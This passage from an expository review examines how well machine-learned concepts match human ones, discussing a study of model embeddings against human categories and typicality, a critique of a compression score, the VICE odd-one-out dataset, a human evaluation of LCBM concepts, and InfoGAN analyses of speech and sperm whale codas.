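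The figure of 0.55 is slightly inflated, because choosing the best layer requires the human categories. More seriously, the detailed results in the appendix don't agree with the main text. They list input-layer AMIs for most of the models, and none is above 0.29 on any of the three studies. BERT-large scores 0.20, 0.27 and 0.16. The same table contains negative values for normalised mutual information, which can't be negative, so at least one column must be mislabelled or miscalculated. The groups probably match the human categories better than chance, but how much better is uncertain.

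The human categories also include some odd items. The bird items include "bat" as an atypical example, and the clothing items include "bandaid". A model that groups bats with other mammals would score lower for doing so.

The models matched typicality less well. The table gives rank correlations for the three studies, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlations use input-layer embeddings except where stated.

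| | Rosch (1973) | Rosch (1975) | McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's text encoder | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| BERT-large, best layer for categories | −0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The layers that separated the categories best were usually worse at reflecting how typical people consider each item to be of its category. Shani and colleagues conclude that the models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss their internal structure.

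That conclusion holds for the embeddings the study tested, but it may underestimate what the models have learned. Llama splits an average item into 2.2 tokens, and its input layer embeds each one separately, before the model has combined them into a meaning. The study compared only embeddings. A large model's answers could match people's much better if it were asked directly whether a robin or a penguin is the more typical bird.

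#### Compression

The third measure led to the paper's best-known claim, that language models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. The score, which should be low, is

L = I(X;C) + β × average squared distance of items from the centre of their group

with β set to 1. The models' k-means groups had lower scores than the human categories at every number of groups tested. Shani and colleagues take this as a sign that models favour statistical compression, while people keep "inefficient" categories that support flexible reasoning.

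The comparison can't show that human categories are inefficient. K-means minimises the squared distance in the second term, measured in the model's own space. People supplied ratings and no embeddings, so the distances for their categories must come from a model too. Suppose a model places four words at positions 0, 1, 3 and 4 on a line. K-means groups 0 with 1 and 3 with 4, which gives a score of 1.25, made up of 1 bit plus an average squared distance of 0.25. If people group 0 with 3 and 1 with 4, their categories also use 1 bit, but the average squared distance is 2.25, for a score of 3.25. The human grouping looks inefficient only because of where the model places the words. In a space based on human judgements, the result could be reversed. Colour vocabularies, for example, came out close to optimal when the distances were those of human vision.

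The value of β also matters because the formula adds bits to squared distances, and multiplying every embedding by ten makes the second term a hundred times larger. If β is 1 and all embeddings have length one, putting every item in a single group gives a score of at most 1, whereas ten equal categories score at least 3.3 before any distance is counted. The best score would then come from a single group, which separates no concepts.

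Shani and colleagues also found no clear correlation between this score and performance on a general knowledge test (r = −0.20). They suggest that compression and capability are separate, but a moderate relationship could easily go undetected with only 13 models.

### Picking the odd one out

A fairer comparison needs a measure of how people arrange objects. Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022) derive one in *VICE* from about 1.5 million human judgements. Participants saw three objects at a time from a set of 1,854, for example a suit, a flamingo and a car, and picked the odd one out. They didn't have to list features or use categories that a researcher chose.

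VICE gives each object a list of numbers, none of them negative and most close to zero. The similarity S of two objects is the sum of the products of their numbers, and the probability that people pair objects y and z, leaving out the third object w, is

exp(S_yz) / [exp(S_yz) + exp(S_yw) + exp(S_zw)]

Training adjusts each object's list of numbers to make the observed choices probable. Each position in the list then becomes a dimension, which a person can try to name from the objects that score highest on it. Some dimensions correspond to categories, and others to function, material or colour.

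VICE predicted 63.8% of choices on new triplets, whereas guessing would get a third right. People often disagree, so even a perfect model would miss some choices. Muttenthaler and colleagues showed each of 1,000 test triplets to 25 people and estimated that such a model could predict only 67.3% of choices. VICE therefore achieves about 90% of the possible improvement over guessing.

This makes the data useful for testing any program that learns concepts of everyday objects. A designer can have the program choose the odd one out using its own similarities and see how close it comes to 67.3%. If it falls well short, VICE's dimensions may show which distinctions it lacks.

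The dimensions are fairly stable. In 20 runs from different starting points, VICE found 44 dimensions on average, and 87% of a run's dimensions typically had a close match in the other runs. For a smaller set of 36 foods, it found five. But the participants for the 1,854 objects were online workers in the United States, and the model assumes that they all share one arrangement of the objects. As Muttenthaler and colleagues note, a chef may classify foods differently from other people. A program for specialists therefore needs their judgements, much as AutoDiscovery's findings needed raters who knew the field.

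### Asking people to use the concepts

Similarity data can't show whether a person will understand a particular machine-learned concept. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) asked 72 people to interpret such concepts. Their system, LCBM, learns yes/no concepts from images using class labels but no concept labels. Its objective rewards concepts that let one network reconstruct the image and another predict its class, and a KL penalty keeps each concept active in a fixed share of images.

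Each participant answered 18 questions, half about LCBM's concepts and half about those of BotCL, a rival system. There were three kinds of question:

- Find the intruder among five images, when the other four illustrate one concept.
- Choose another image that belongs with four examples of a concept.
- Name the concept in one or two words, or write "no pattern".

People did better with LCBM's concepts on all three. They were up to 25 percentage points more accurate at finding intruders and up to 64 points more accurate at completing a set. Different people also gave the same concept more similar names.

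These gaps are large, but they rest on few concepts. If everyone saw the same questions, the 648 answers about LCBM cover only nine questions. The study also drew its images from those that activated each concept most strongly, so it shows that people understand a concept's clearest examples, but not whether they would agree with the system about the ordinary or borderline images that make up most of a collection. A repeat of the study would be more informative if it picked concepts at random and included some images that the system only narrowly classified.

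One of LCBM's concepts for CIFAR-10 was animals on light backgrounds. People could probably easily spot an image that didn't belong among such pictures, but few would think of animals on light backgrounds as a category.

De Santis and colleagues also compared the concepts with existing human annotations. They paired each annotated concept with its best match, and the table gives the resulting F1 scores, where 1 means perfect agreement.

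| | Digits (odd or even) | Digits (addition) | CIFAR-100 | Skin lesions | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCBM | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| SENN | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| LF-CBM | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| BotCL (better version) | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

The most striking result is in the first column, where LCBM's ten concepts turned out to be the ten digits, although the only labels were "odd" and "even". Its designers had set the number of concepts to exactly ten, and they also matched the number of human concepts on the other datasets in the table. LCBM's lead over the next best system is at most 0.27, less than the 0.36 that De Santis and colleagues report, because they compare it with LF-CBM even where SENN did better. On skin lesions it ties with LF-CBM, which uses a language model to list likely concepts in advance. Scores of 0.55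 to 0.60 on the harder datasets suggest that many of the concepts only roughly match the human ones.

### Speech and sperm whales

All these tests need someone who knows the right categories. Gašper Beguš and colleagues have used InfoGAN-type networks on one kind of sound where people can check the result and another where they can't.

In *CiwGAN and fiwGAN* (2021), Beguš adapted InfoGAN to raw audio, so that its generator turns a code into a sound, and trained it on recordings of individual English words without labels. After training, particular codes produced particular words, and any English speaker could check this by listening. Setting a code to values far outside the training range made the output more consistent, which made it easier to tell what the code stood for.

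One network also produced something that sounded like "start", although none of its training words, which included "suit" and "dark", contained "st". English speakers recognise this as a plausible new combination of familiar sounds, but in an unknown language, a listener could not tell such a combination from a mistake.

Sperm whales present that difficulty. They exchange short patterns of clicks called codas, which biologists classify by the number and timing of the clicks. Beguš, Leban and Gero (2023), in *Approaching an Unknown Communication System by Latent Space Exploration and Causal Inference*, trained a similar network on recorded codas. They then set its code variables to extreme values one at a time and measured how the sounds it produced changed.

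The number of clicks and the regularity of their timing changed, in line with the biologists' classification. Some acoustic properties that the usual classification ignores, such as the clicks' average frequency, also changed. The first result is a partial check on the method, since the network had received no information about coda types. The second should be treated as a hypothesis, because InfoGAN's objective rewards any difference that a network can detect in the sound, and the frequencies in a recording can also depend on the whale's distance from the microphone and the direction it is facing.

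Beguš and colleagues followed up the hypothesis by examining the recordings directly. They described recurring frequency patterns, which they compare to vowels, in the codas of many individual whales. This recurrence makes the patterns less likely to be an accident of recording, but it does not show whether whales treat them as different. One way to test that would be to play whales codas that differ only in frequency and see whether they respond differently.
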